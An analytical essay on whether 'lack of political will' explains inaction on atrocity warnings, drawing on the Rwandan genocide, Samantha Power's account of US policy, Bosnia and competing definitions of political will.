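# Does "lack of political will" explain the failure to act on atrocity warnings?

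## Warnings, inaction and the competing explanations

A mass atrocity is large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians, such as genocide, crimes against humanity or ethnic cleansing. The term has no formal legal definition, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. At a United Nations summit in 2005, heads of state and government accepted a duty to protect their populations from genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. Of these four, only ethnic cleansing lacks a definition in international law, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Defining the Four Mass Atrocity Crimes* (2018).

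The legal categories are poorly suited to prevention. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, which excludes the mass killing of political opponents. War crimes, by contrast, can include acts as minor as misusing an enemy's flag, so Woocher (2007), in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, proposes that analysts watch only for massive and serious ones.

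Governments and the United Nations often receive warnings of atrocities but take no adequate step to prevent them. Researchers call this the warning-response gap. The usual explanation is that leaders lacked political will, meaning they did not want the outcome enough to do what it required. In December 1999, the United Nations published an independent inquiry into its own conduct during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The inquiry's three members blamed "a persistent lack of political will by Member States". The writer Samantha Power said that American leaders did not act "because they did not want to", a line the political scientist Anjali Dayal quotes in War on the Rocks' *Beyond ‘Do Something’* (2018).

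Three other explanations compete with "lack of political will." The warnings may have been too vague to act on. Leaders may not have known what intervention would require or whether it would work. Or the institutions that receive warnings may habitually avoid risk, whatever their leaders want. Any of these could explain why little or nothing followed a warning, so inaction alone is not enough to tell them apart.

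### Signs, warnings and early warning

A sign is a fact that points to danger, such as a militia's hidden stock of rifles. A warning is a message telling a particular recipient that harm is likely, such as a cable to headquarters about the rifles.

Early warning has no universally accepted definition. Woocher uses the term to mean collecting, analysing and communicating information about escalating situations early enough for someone to respond effectively. In practice, analysts first rate countries on slow-changing traits, such as regime type or a history of mass killing, to produce a manageable watch list. They then follow events in those countries closely. Finally, they have to warn someone who can act, and Woocher thinks that weakness at this last stage can largely cancel good work at the others.

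The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) is one current watch list. The project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs, defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians, targeted as members of a group, within twelve months. Myanmar, Chad and Sudan head its ranking for 2025–26. India comes fourth and is the highest-ranked country with no mass killing already under way. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that the project put India's chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026 at 7.5 percent. That is a worrying risk, but it still leaves a more than 90 percent chance that no new mass killing will occur. The list doesn't identify a perpetrator or a date, and the project offers it as a reason to look more closely at a country, which is a more modest claim than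 a warning.

### Rwanda, 1990 to 1994

Rwanda is the usual example in arguments about the warning-response gap. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a movement of exiles from the country's Tutsi minority, invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana, who led a Hutu-dominated government, asked Belgium and France for military support. Tanzania, the United States, France, Belgium and the Organization of African Unity took part in the peace talks that followed. On 4 August 1993 the two sides signed the Arusha Peace Agreement, in which they agreed to share power in a transitional government, merge their armies, and have a neutral international force supervise the process.

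A week later the United Nations published a report by Waly Bacre Ndiaye, a human rights investigator who had visited Rwanda in April. Ndiaye described massacres whose victims, mostly Tutsi, had been chosen "solely because of their membership of a certain ethnic group", and discussed whether the word genocide might apply. The United Nations inquiry concluded that key people in the UN system seemed to have largely ignored the report. Most of the dates and numbers here come from that inquiry.

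The Rwandan parties asked for 4,260 troops, but Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed 2,548. On 5 October 1993, days after American troops had taken heavy casualties in Somalia, the Security Council created the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR). Its mandate was narrower than Boutros-Ghali had recommended and left out helping to recover weapons. UNAMIR's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, reached Kigali, the capital, on 22 October.

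By the end of 1993 the parties had deadlocked over the transitional government, and violence in November and December had killed about 60 people. On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled headquarters about an informant's report of an arms cache and a suspected plan to exterminate the Tutsi of Kigali, but headquarters forbade the raid he planned. In February the mission reported grenade attacks, assassinations and militias stockpiling arms, and asked again for permission to go after the weapons. Headquarters still interpreted the mandate as allowing UNAMIR only to support the Rwandan police. On 5 April the Council extended the mission by just under four months and made its continued support depend on progress with the peace agreement.

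At about 20.30 on 6 April, attackers shot down the plane carrying Habyarimana and the president of Burundi as it came in to land at Kigali. The Presidential Guard had set up its first roadblock by 21.18. The next day Rwandan soldiers killed the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and ten Belgian peacekeepers, while guardsmen went to the homes of opposition politicians. Soldiers, militiamen and civilians killed Tutsi across the country, along with moderate Hutu.

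Belgium decided to pull its troops out and lobbied for the whole mission to leave. On 21 April the Security Council voted unanimously to cut UNAMIR to about 270. Eight days later Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider. By then an estimated 200,000 people were dead. On 17 May the Council voted to enlarge the force to a planned 5,500, but few governments offered troops. The genocide ended on 19 July, when the RPF set up a new government. Scholars still disagree about what a stronger force could have achieved.

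The death toll is also uncertain. The inquiry put it at approximately 800,000. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers* (1999) points out that a UN expert who had arrived at the same figure included people who died of other causes. The organization's researchers concluded that the genocide killed at least half a million people, about three quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi.

Most estimates of Tutsi deaths subtract the number of survivors from the number of Tutsi in Rwanda just before the genocide. Both numbers are uncertain. The 1991 census put Tutsi at 8.4 percent of the population, but some Tutsi had registered as Hutu to escape discrimination, and local records from 1987 give 10.6 percent. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, applied the higher share to the 1991 population, which gives 754,713 Tutsi. At 2.5 percent growth a year, that number would have reached about 812,000 by the end of July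 1994. Subtracting between 150,000 and 250,000 survivors leaves 562,000 to 662,000 dead. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, estimated 491,000 to 522,000. The Rwandan government's count, from a census of victims in 2000, is 1,074,017.

There is good reason to give the death toll as a range. Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025), in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, tested a closely related method, which projects total population figures from before and after a crisis and subtracts one from the other. They found that its errors are often large and unpredictable, because it needs more precise inputs than are usually available in such places. The demographic work allows little more precision than a range of half a million to two thirds of a million Tutsi killed, with Hutu victims in addition.

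### Six reasons for passivity

Three years after the genocide, George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) gave six reasons why leaders who receive a warning may not act. They may see little at stake. The signs may be ambiguous, or analysts may lack a good theory for reading them. Officials may fear raising a false alarm, or may have too much else to deal with. Leaders may also fear that a first step will draw them in further than they want to go.

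Woocher expects that Security Council members will often see no vital interest in acting on a warning of genocide, and concludes that a single message will almost never be enough to persuade them to act.

Warning signs can be ambiguous even to observers on the spot, as they were in Kigali in late February 1994. After the murders of two party leaders, Dallaire reported on 23 February that there was abundant information about weapons distribution and death-squad target lists. The next day Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the UN's civilian head of mission, wrote that there was no conclusive evidence of an ethnic motive behind that week's violence, and on 2 March Dallaire himself discounted such a motive. Anyone who knows about the genocide that began in April will find this hard to believe, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past warnings as clearer than they were once the outcome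 is known.

The theory used to interpret warning signs is better for identifying countries at risk than for predicting when killing will begin. Woocher examined the leading statistical model of its time, developed by the political scientist Barbara Harff, which uses six traits, including autocracy, a past genocide and an exclusionary ideology in the ruling elite. Harff could identify with 74 percent accuracy which internal wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997 had led to genocide or politically motivated mass killing. But the model applies to countries already in crisis, and 18 of the 39 episodes of such killing between 1955 and 2002 began less than a year after the crisis did. A list drawn up once a year would miss many of those. The data also arrive late, so Harff had to use figures from 2002 and 2003 for an analysis in February 2005.

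People who issue warnings reasonably fear false alarms, because they will need others to listen to them again. Woocher describes the analyst's position as a choice between neglecting a situation that is escalating and "crying wolf" over one that is not. The problem is made worse because even a warning that leads to successful prevention can look like a false alarm afterwards, since the predicted killing does not occur in either case.

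As for overload, Woocher cites the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr's observation that international officials already have more information than they can handle and mostly need ways to filter it. In 2007 the UN's special adviser on preventing genocide had two full-time professional staff. Troops and money run short as well as attention. When a Rwandan delegation came to New York in September 1993 to ask the UN to send a force quickly, Boutros-Ghali pointed to the demands for troops in Somalia and Bosnia and the UN's financial crisis.

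Only one item on George and Holl's list, the fear of being drawn in, involves "political will". In that case, leaders believe the warning but still hold back. In the other cases, the failure comes earlier, when readers don't believe the warning or never give it their full attention. If George and Holl are right, lack of will is one of several reasons a warning may not lead to action.

The six reasons can be sorted among the four competing accounts, though not neatly.

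| Reason for passivity | Will | Vague warnings | Unclear costs | Risk-averse institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low perceived stakes | main | | also | |
| Equivocal signs | also | main | | |
| Weak theory | | main | also | |
| Fear of false alarms | | also | | main |
| Overload | also | | | main |
| Fear of being drawn in | main | | also | also |

In the table, low stakes come under will because leaders who see little at stake will make little effort, though George and Holl use the word more narrowly. Low stakes also bear on costs, since a leader who hardly values an outcome will think almost any sacrifice for it too great. Equivocal signs belong with vague warnings, but they also make motivated disbelief easier, in which a leader discounts a warning because accepting it would force an unwelcome decision. Where theory is weak, people who cannot say how violence escalates will also struggle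 to say how an intervention would affect it. Officials who fear raising a false alarm may make their warnings vague, which others later complain about. Overload fits the table least well, because an overloaded office may still be willing to act, yet which warnings reach leaders depends partly on what those leaders care about.

None of the reasons on the list falls mainly under unclear costs, probably because the list is more about how leaders receive warnings than what they could do about them.

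Several of these explanations can fit the same decision. In the consultations before the vote of 21 April 1994, Nigeria told the Council that the non-aligned members preferred to strengthen UNAMIR but could not support that option because the political will was missing. According to the Secretariat's record in the United Nations inquiry, the United Kingdom replied that strengthening the force was not feasible, since Somalia had shown how rapidly and dangerously conditions could change. The vote is equally compatible with reading Britain's answer as an honest estimate of the danger, an excuse, or institutional caution after Somalia.

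The explanations therefore have to be checked in order. First, the claim about will needs evidence of what leaders wanted that is independent of their inaction. Otherwise it is circular, because its only support is the inaction it is meant to explain. The next check is whether the warning was specific, credible and early enough for its recipient to choose a response. After that come the options, including what each would have required and could have achieved, and then the institution's rules and its habits about risk. A leader who ignored a warning that nobody could have used, or who had no option to act, has not yet shown a lack of will.

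## The argument that leaders knew and chose not to act

The most detailed case for the political-will explanation concerns the United States during the genocide in Rwanda. Samantha Power had covered the war in Bosnia as a reporter, and she later spent three years investigating why the American government had done so little for the Tutsi. Power (2001), in *Bystanders to Genocide*, took issue with the usual answers, which were that Washington did not know, did not care, or could have done nothing useful. Her own argument has four steps:

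1. Officials in Washington knew enough to see that Hutu extremists were exterminating the Tutsi, or could have known if they had wanted to.
2. They could have saved lives by means well short of sending American troops to fight.
3. They expected no political penalty at home for doing nothing, and feared a heavy one if an intervention went wrong.
4. They therefore did not act because they did not want to.

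The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people who know of a disaster and are in a position to reduce it will do so if they want to enough. With that added, the argument is about the officials' political will, which is a separate matter from whether they were indifferent to the victims.

### Power's evidence

For the article, Power conducted sixty interviews with officials of all ranks at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. She also talked to dozens of other people, including Rwandan, European and UN officials, peacekeepers and journalists. The National Security Archive, a nonprofit group, gave her hundreds of pages of records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records are probably stronger evidence than the interviews, because her interviewees knew how many people had died and had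 reputations to defend. A memo from April 1994 shows what someone was willing to write before anyone knew the outcome.

*A Problem from Hell* (Power, 2002) examines American responses to a century of genocides. Power interviewed more than 300 Americans, most of them officials. Every president from Nixon to Clinton had faced decisions about genocide, and she found that they responded in very similar ways, whatever their party or view of the world. If such different presidents all held back, the cause probably lies more in the incentives of the office than in any one president's character. But a history of genocides leaves out any that early action prevented, so we cannot learn from it how often governments do act in time.

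### Knowing, and avoiding knowing

Joyce Leader, the deputy head of the US embassy in Kigali, told Power that by eight o'clock on the morning after the plane crash she knew the killing of Tutsi was systematic. People were telephoning to tell her who was dying. She later told colleagues in Washington that war, political murder and genocide were happening at once. On 10 April the *New York Times* reported on its front page a Red Cross claim that tens of thousands were dead. The next day, staff briefing a senior Pentagon official wrote that hundreds of thousands would die unless both sides returned to the peace process. By 26 April an intelligence analyst had identified the ringleaders and reported that they meant to exterminate the Tutsi.

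A year before Power's article, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about two weeks into the killing. Power accepts that the civil war, the closure of the embassy, confused press reports and the Rwandan government's lies hid the extent of the killing. But she argues that mid-level officials knew what the killers intended, and that their superiors could have known within a week of the crash. The difference of about a week greatly affects how many people a rescue force could have reached, but it matters less for the argument about will, because the United States was still resisting Dallaire's plan for reinforcements in the first half of May, when on either account it knew of the genocide.

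Power's claim that officials avoided knowing is harder to establish. In Kigali in 1998, Clinton said that people like him, sitting in offices, "did not fully appreciate" the depth and speed of the killing. Power answers that they could have failed to appreciate it only by ignoring the newspapers and their own intelligence reports. They could have ordered satellite photographs of mass graves or intercepted military radio traffic, but she found no evidence that any senior policymaker did.

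Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, gave Samantha Power several possible explanations for his conduct during the Rwandan genocide. He might have blocked out the killing to avoid facing it, though he was convinced he had not. He might not have cared about Africa, which he didn't believe either. He thought it most likely that he had been busy with Bosnia and Haiti, or had assumed the government was doing all it could. Power concludes that, given the press coverage, he must have looked away. That is a reasonable inference, but an official overloaded with other crises would have behaved in much the same way.

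She has firmer evidence that officials avoided the word "genocide". In a paper dated 1 May, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense urged caution about calls for an investigation, because a finding of genocide could commit the government "to actually 'do something'". Secretary of State Warren Christopher did not let diplomats use the term until 21 May, and then only with restrictions. This is better evidence of reluctance than of motivated disbelief, because people who refuse to use a word because of what it would oblige them to do have usually understood the facts.

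Some warnings never reached leaders. In a talk about her book at the Carnegie Council, Power described State Department staff who heard the early warnings about Rwanda but did not pass them up because they assumed nobody above them would want to hear them. Lack of will at the top can thus keep warnings from leaders without any leader suppressing them. The claim that "leaders knew" is therefore sometimes too simple, even where leaders' own priorities kept them from finding out.

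UN officials also held back requests because they expected Washington to refuse. Dallaire thought he needed 5,000 troops for Rwanda, but asked for about half that number after his superiors told him the United States would never pay for so many. Power (2004), in *Remember the Blood Frenzy of Rwanda*, writes that Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, did not raise the alarm about Dallaire's January cable because he believed the Americans and their allies would not confront the militias. Power thinks Annan judged Washington correctly but should still have spoken up. A government's reluctance can therefore stop a proposal before anyone makes it, leaving no refusal on record.

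### What Washington did instead

Power lists many things the United States could have done without fighting. Senior officials could have denounced the organisers by name and threatened to prosecute them, called for Rwanda's removal from its seat on the Security Council, jammed the radio station that was inciting the killers, or found troops and aircraft to reinforce UNAMIR. She needs to show only that officials had reason to think some of these steps would save lives, not that any would have stopped the genocide. About 25,000 Rwandans survived for a time at positions that UN personnel held, even after the force had shrunk to 503 peacekeepers.

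The most damaging item in her account is an action the government took on 15 April, when Christopher instructed Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, to demand the withdrawal of all UNAMIR personnel and to oppose any attempt to keep some of them in Rwanda. He wrote that he had fully considered the humanitarian reasons for staying. Albright and some African governments objected, so Washington lobbied instead for a drastic cut, which the Council approved on 21 April. For this decision at least, the written instruction keeps the explanation from being circular.

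The cable does not establish why Christopher wanted the peacekeepers out. Belgium, which had lost ten soldiers and was leaving, had asked for American support so that it would not appear to be leaving alone. Richard Clarke, who ran peacekeeping policy at the NSC and heavily influenced the cable, told Power that the remaining force could do nothing to help anyone. He was wrong, since the force was protecting 25,000 people, but misjudging what it could do is different from not wanting to help.

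### The penalty for doing nothing

About two weeks into the genocide, Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch met Lake and asked how she could get the government to act. He told her to make more noise, because the phones were not ringing. Pat Schroeder, a congresswoman from Colorado, said that some groups were terribly concerned about Rwanda's gorillas, but that people did not know what could be done about the human beings. Major newspapers did not call for intervention. Clinton never gathered his senior advisers to discuss the killings, and this did not hurt him politically.

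In a simple model, leaders act if the value they place on the lives they might save, plus the political penalty they expect for doing nothing, exceeds the losses they expect from acting, including those from failure. On Power's account, leaders expected almost no penalty for doing nothing about Rwanda, while the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia the previous October had made the likely losses from acting look very large. Concern for the victims alone would have had to outweigh those losses.

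Bosnia offers a rough test of this argument, because the same president faced both crises at the same time. Newspaper columnists demanded action in Bosnia week after week, and several State Department officials resigned over it. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, had visited the region and pressed for years to lift the arms embargo on the Bosnian Muslims. After Serb forces overran Srebrenica in July 1995, he won enough votes to override a presidential veto. Lifting the embargo would have driven European peacekeepers out of Bosnia, and American troops would have had to go in to extract them. Doing nothing had become politically damaging for Clinton, who complained to aides that he was "getting creamed". NATO began a heavy bombing campaign within weeks.

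Power called this the first time in the twentieth century that doing nothing about genocide had been politically damaging, and summed up her book as "politics, politics, politics". Comparing Bosnia with Rwanda supports her, though the two cases differ in other ways. Bosnia is in Europe, television had shown the war for years, and the United States had already staked some of its credibility there. Dole himself had said of Rwanda on 10 April 1994 that the United States had no national interest there. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the pressure on Clinton over Bosnia took about three years to become irresistible, while the genocide in Rwanda lasted about a hundred days.

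### Three meanings of "did not want to"

People who say that leaders did not want to act may mean that the leaders did not care (V was close to zero), that they cared but not enough to accept the burdens of acting (V was real but smaller than C), or that they rightly followed voters who had not asked for action (they set their own V aside).

Power reports some evidence of indifference. Clinton had met the Rwandan activist Monique Mujawamariya at the White House in 1993, and when she disappeared at the start of the genocide he asked about her repeatedly. Once she was safe, he apparently lost interest in Rwanda. But other officials plainly cared. Prudence Bushnell, a deputy assistant secretary of state, set her alarm for two in the morning to phone Rwandan commanders and warn them they would be held responsible. In July, when refugees poured into Zaire and Tanzania, Lake ran a large relief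 effort and told colleagues that the president wanted it done whatever it took. If Lake and Clinton simply did not care, it is difficult to explain why they responded to suffering in the same region a few months later, when helping no longer meant confronting the killers.

Leaders who cite a lack of public support have a respectable argument, since elected leaders arguably should not risk soldiers' lives for a cause their voters have not endorsed. Power objects that leaders helped to produce the silence they later cited, by avoiding the word "genocide" and describing the killing as civil war. She is only partly right, because the newspapers that informed officials also informed the public. A better objection is that silence is poor evidence of what voters want when no leader has put a proposal to them. The administration also pressed for the removal of other countries' peacekeepers without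 voters having asked for it.

Her evidence best supports the claim that officials cared but would not accept the burdens of acting. They often feared a larger commitment than the step being proposed. When colleagues proposed supporting "attempts" to achieve a ceasefire, a Pentagon official wanted the wording changed to "political efforts", for fear of signing up to contribute troops. George and Holl described this fear of being drawn in. It makes political will hard to measure, because officials who refuse a small step may really be refusing the larger one they expect to follow.

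Michael Barnett, a political scientist and an ally of Power's, adds a possibility that none of the three meanings covers. He worked at the US mission to the UN in 1994 and probably wrote talking points for withdrawing the peacekeepers. When he introduced Power at the Carnegie Council, he recalled that decent people at the UN had believed staying out was right, because another failure after Somalia might end peacekeeping. Power found the same reasoning in Washington. These officials had plenty of will, but they used it to protect peacekeeping as an institution.

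### Who makes the argument now

Gregory Stanton, the founder of the advocacy group Genocide Watch, holds a stronger version of Power's view. In *Looking Backward into The Future* (2024), he writes that political will failed in Rwanda, Bosnia and Darfur, and that early warning was not lacking. Stanton worked at the State Department in 1994 and says he read the same cables that officials used to brief Clinton. In one of them, sent on 7 April, the Defense Department called the killings genocide, and Stanton considers Clinton's later plea of ignorance a lie. Yet he also says that the US ambassador and the State Department's lawyers thought the killings were part of a civil war. If so, some of the people whose advice mattered had misunderstood what was happening.

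If leaders lack the will to act, the remedy is to create it. In 2004 Power urged readers to press their leaders to make preventing genocide a priority. Stanton wants a movement on the scale of the campaign against slavery, and cites Barack Obama's election campaigns as proof that people can build political will from the ground up. The coalition he helped found has 120 member organisations in 31 countries. But he also recommends a UN military force, a police force for the International Criminal Court and a conference to amend the UN Charter, which he hopes will remove the great powers' veto. Those proposals imply that institutions are part of the problem, and that stronger public demand might not be enough.

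Campaigning also works least well early on, when prevention would do most good. In a 2010 address, the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, called generating political will the greatest challenge in preventing mass violence. It noted that shocking pictures are one of the main ways to mobilise the public, and that there are none before the killing starts. It proposed combining better use of the media with stronger international norms, more capable institutions and closer cooperation between governments and outside experts.

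Recent UN statements are less specific about the cause. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres, in remarks an aide delivered to the General Assembly in July 2026, said early warning signs are too often ignored and responses come too late. His 2025 report described a persistent gap between promises and action despite a better understanding of risk, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. Presenting that report, Guterres said member states still strongly supported the responsibility to protect, the principle governments had accepted in 2005, according to remarks published by the United Nations. A government gives up almost nothing by expressing such support, so the support is little evidence of what it would sacrifice to act.

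In 2026, Guterres proposed that governments treat atrocity prevention as a routine task, much as they treat public health, with continuous monitoring that lets leaders act earlier, according to the Global Centre's summary. Gareth Evans, who co-chaired the commission that devised the responsibility to protect, puts more weight on individuals. In *The Birth of R2P* (2026), he credits a few determined leaders and diplomats with the principle's adoption and hopes that the next generation "will step up".

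Advocates writing about Sudan have been blunter. Gavin (2026), in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*, wrote that there were many warnings before the massacre in the city of El Fasher but they made no difference, and that little had changed when the United States voiced "deep concern" about another city, El Obeid. This describes the gap between warning and response but does not explain it.

### The national-interest reply

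Some defenders of inaction accept most of Power's facts but reject her verdict. They argue that a government's first duty is to its own citizens, whom a massacre abroad may not affect, and that troops and money committed to a rescue are unavailable for threats that do affect them. On this view, a president who weighs these considerations and stays out has made a judgement, and calling that a failure of will is misleading.

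In a 2019 essay in The American Interest, a writer with some 15 years' experience in atrocity prevention described this position without fully sharing it. Officials who oppose intervention usually say its likely downsides are too great, and seldom say they don't care about the victims. Advocates of action therefore have to overcome opposition, which is different from rousing people who have no view. The writer's extreme example is Chechnya, where no American president would have invaded Russia to stop a genocide because it might have led to nuclear war. In 2011 Obama declared preventing mass atrocities a core national security interest, but in Syria he prioritized staying out of another Middle Eastern war.

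Power accepts much of this argument. She told her Carnegie Council audience that her book supported the political scientist John Mearsheimer's description of how governments behave. He holds that states do and should act on national interest. In the article she had even called the American response to Rwanda a system that "in effect worked". Clinton and his advisers wanted to avoid a conflict that did not threaten American interests, to reassure Congress and to limit the political and moral damage to themselves, and they largely succeeded. She disagrees with Mearsheimer about whether governments ought to behave this way.

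The inaction over Rwanda reflected a considered judgement about general policy, but top officials gave the particular case much less thought. Clarke had spent more than a year on a presidential directive listing sixteen factors to weigh before the United States supported or joined a peacekeeping mission, and he told Power that he would do the same again. Yet the cabinet never met to discuss Rwanda, Power found that nobody ever debated sending American troops, and Lake never saw the cable demanding UNAMIR's withdrawal.

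The argument from cost is also weaker for inexpensive measures. The American Interest article compares cheap preventive measures to earthquake relief, which American presidents provide without asking whether it serves a vital interest. On 19 May 1994, two days after the Security Council voted to enlarge UNAMIR, the UN asked Washington for fifty armoured vehicles. Pentagon and UN officials argued over whether to use wheeled or tracked vehicles, whether the UN should buy or lease them, and who would pay for shipping. The vehicles did not start moving until 19 June, and the genocide was over before they arrived. National interest can explain the refusal to send American troops, but it does not easily explain a month's delay in equipping a force the United States had just voted for. Defense Department rules caused some of that delay by barring the army from preparing the vehicles until the contracts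 were signed.

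## Making the explanation testable

Power could use interviews, internal memos and a cabled instruction to judge what American officials wanted. People who blame a lack of political will usually have much less evidence. Hehir (2015) argued in *The Viability of the "Responsibility to Prevent"* that atrocity prevention depends on the political will of states, particularly the five permanent members of the Security Council. That may well be true, but testing it requires some way to tell whether a state has the will other than waiting to see what the state does.

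### Why the explanation can be circular

The political scientist Steve Saideman put the objection bluntly in a blog post of February 2014, when commentators were blaming a lack of will for inaction in Syria. The reasoning he objected to goes like this:

1. A government receives a warning of mass killing and does not act.
2. An observer explains the inaction by saying that the government lacked political will.
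3. When someone asks how the observer knows this, the observer points out that the government did not act.

An observer who infers a lack of political will from inaction is using the inaction both as the thing to explain and as proof of the explanation. As Saideman noted, people reason the same way about success. When a policy goes through, they take that as evidence that there was the will for it, so no result could count against explaining outcomes by political will.

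Hammergren had already met this problem at the US Agency for International Development, after 12 years of managing court-reform projects in Latin America. In *Political Will, Constituency Building, and Public Support in Rule of Law Programs* (1998), she described political will as "never defined except by its absence". The agency's evaluators warned against starting a reform without it, but they did not say how much was enough, except that a programme that failed must have had too little. They also did not say whose will counted in a country where the powerful disagreed.

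When she looked at the projects themselves, she found almost no government that had shown much interest in court reform before a donor decided to sponsor it, with Colombia and Peru as possible exceptions. Many of the projects changed the courts anyway, and support often grew as the work went on. Leaders' indifference sometimes helped, because it let reformers work without interference. So strong will at the outset was not a precondition for these reforms, and she could not have found that out by inferring will from success. Court reform is an imperfect guide to stopping a massacre, because a donor cannot send in troops without a president's attention.

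Inaction is some evidence that a government lacked the will to act, since leaders who don't care presumably fail to act more often than leaders who do. But it is weak evidence if leaders who care usually fail to act as well. Suppose that unwilling governments do nothing about 95 percent of warnings, and willing ones do nothing about 80 percent, because the warnings are vague or no good option exists. An observer who starts out thinking the two kinds of government equally common, and then sees one do nothing, should put the chance that it was unwilling at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent, only slightly above the initial 50 percent. These figures are invented, but inaction is the usual outcome. The Security Council has authorised coercive measures in only eight atrocity situations since 2005, according to Whidden (2025), in *The Politics of Peace Enforcement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis.

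### Tautologies, labels and shallow causes

"Lack of political will" can go wrong in three ways, and critics who call it circular often run them together.

"Lack of political will" may be a tautology, because some speakers use "had the will" to mean "acted". One test is to ask whether a government could have had the will and still failed to act. If the speaker says no, the phrase only restates the failure to act and doesn't explain it.

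A speaker may use "lack of political will" to mean something other than the inaction itself, without saying what it is or how it stopped the government from acting. Saideman listed five things that people might mean: politicians lack incentives, they lack resolve, they lack effective options, countries cannot agree on what to do, or they cannot agree on who will do it. Only the first two are about what leaders want. A campaign to pressure politicians might supply an incentive, but it would do little for a government with no workable plan. Saideman concluded that the phrase explains nothing and that people should drop it, which goes too far if one can find out which of the five a speaker means.

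"Lack of political will" may also be a true but shallow explanation, if leaders did not want to act but the explanation leaves out why. Power's account of Rwanda avoids this fault by explaining officials' reluctance in terms of the penalties they expected for acting and for doing nothing.

In *Understanding change as politics not political will*, published by the British government, Pedley (2024) advises aid officials to get past shallow explanations by asking who could bring about a change, what would motivate them and what stands in their way. He compares teacher absenteeism in two districts in Ghana. In one, where absenteeism was common, the district's chief executive and its member of parliament were competing for their party's nomination. The chief executive preferred to build classrooms and teachers' housing, which voters could see, over less visible work on getting teachers to turn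 up. In the other district there was little rivalry, officials worked together, and absenteeism was much lower. It would be true to say that the first district lacked the will to deal with absent teachers, but the rivalry explains why, and the comparison with the second district provides some evidence for that explanation.

Pedley also stresses collective action problems, in which all parties would gain from a joint effort but fail to make it because each waits for the others or because they cannot coordinate. This explanation fits UN peacekeeping well, as the shortage of troops for the enlarged UNAMIR showed.

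The weakness of Pedley's approach is that almost any failure will involve at least one of his possible constraints, which include laws, unwritten rules, staff, money, allies, superiors, opponents and timing. An analyst who finds a constraint every time has replaced one unfalsifiable explanation with another, and will never identify a leader who could have acted but didn't want to. Pedley accepts that political will "remains relevant", so the term still needs a definition.

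### The broad definition

In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) tried to make the term useful to people who study and promote policy. Their short definition of political will is how firmly key decision-makers support a specific remedy for a specific problem. Their longer definition has four components, each with its own evidence. The last column of the table adds the rival explanation of inaction that each component incorporates.

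| Component | Evidence for it | Rival account it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient set of decision-makers | Who can approve, carry out or block the policy | Risk-averse institutions |
| A common understanding of a problem on the formal agenda | Whether decision-makers describe the problem in similar terms, how senior they are and how much they discuss it | Vague warnings |
| Commitment to supporting the policy | Incentives, time spent on analysis, promises that would be embarrassing to break, pressure from constituents | None |
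| A commonly perceived, potentially effective solution | Whether they describe the remedy in similar terms, and whether it has money, enforcement powers and the support of those who must carry it out | Unclear costs and benefits |

Post and colleagues avoid circularity by treating political will as a matter of intention. They count a policy's success only as after-the-fact evidence that the will existed. They also hold that will belongs to groups, so one person's preferences amount to political will only if that person is a dictator who can impose them on everyone else.

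Their example is American health-care reform. In early 2010 the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and with it the 60 votes they needed to end debate. Under the broad definition, political will fell with that election, even if every remaining senator wanted reform as much as before. Party leaders then had the House pass the Senate's existing bill and amended it through a budget procedure that avoided the 60-vote requirement. That restored a sufficient set of decision-makers without anyone having to want reform more.

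The broad definition of political will is useful to a campaigner because it shows which part is missing and therefore what to work on, but it is much less useful for choosing between explanations of inaction. When the Security Council voted on UNAMIR on 21 April 1994, its members did not share a view of the killing, which some governments still described as civil war. They had no agreed plan for a stronger force, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed one. Political will in the broad sense was therefore absent, and it would have been absent whether the real problem was unclear warnings, fear of another Somalia or the Council's own rules. Under this definition, a critic who says "the warnings were too vague" is making the same claim as a defender of the political-will explanation, so both can be right.

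Post and colleagues would probably not mind, since they describe their scheme as a measurement tool and say it is not a causal theory. But people who say "leaders lacked the will" nearly always mean it as a cause, and usually as an accusation. If the term also covers bad information and unworkable plans, they will be accusing some leaders who did nothing wrong.

The first component can also make the explanation circular again. Post and colleagues describe a sufficient set as a combination of decision-makers "implying success", so after any failure an analyst can say that the set must have been insufficient. To prevent this, the analyst has to define the set from the institution's rules before looking at the result. For a Security Council resolution, that means votes from at least nine of the fifteen members and no veto.

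### The narrow definition

*Commitment* is the only component that is not also part of a rival account, and it is close to what most people mean by will. *Understanding ‘Political Will’*, an appendix to a development study on the British government's website, defines political will solely in terms of commitment, as one political figure's determination to speak and act in ways that will bring about a result he or she wants. The definition deliberately leaves out weak administration, lack of money, institutional obstacles and opposition from interest groups. It also excludes collective will, on the ground that it is misleading to treat a group as if it had a mind.

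A leader who commits scarce time, money and political capital, and takes risks, shows political will. The researchers applied this test to Digvijay Singh, a reforming politician in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, who accepted every recommendation of a conference of Dalits (the castes formerly called untouchable) although many other voters would object. They considered his incentives and interviewed Singh and an aide who had been with him when he decided. They admit that such evidence can make an account of what a leader thought or felt plausible, but cannot prove it.

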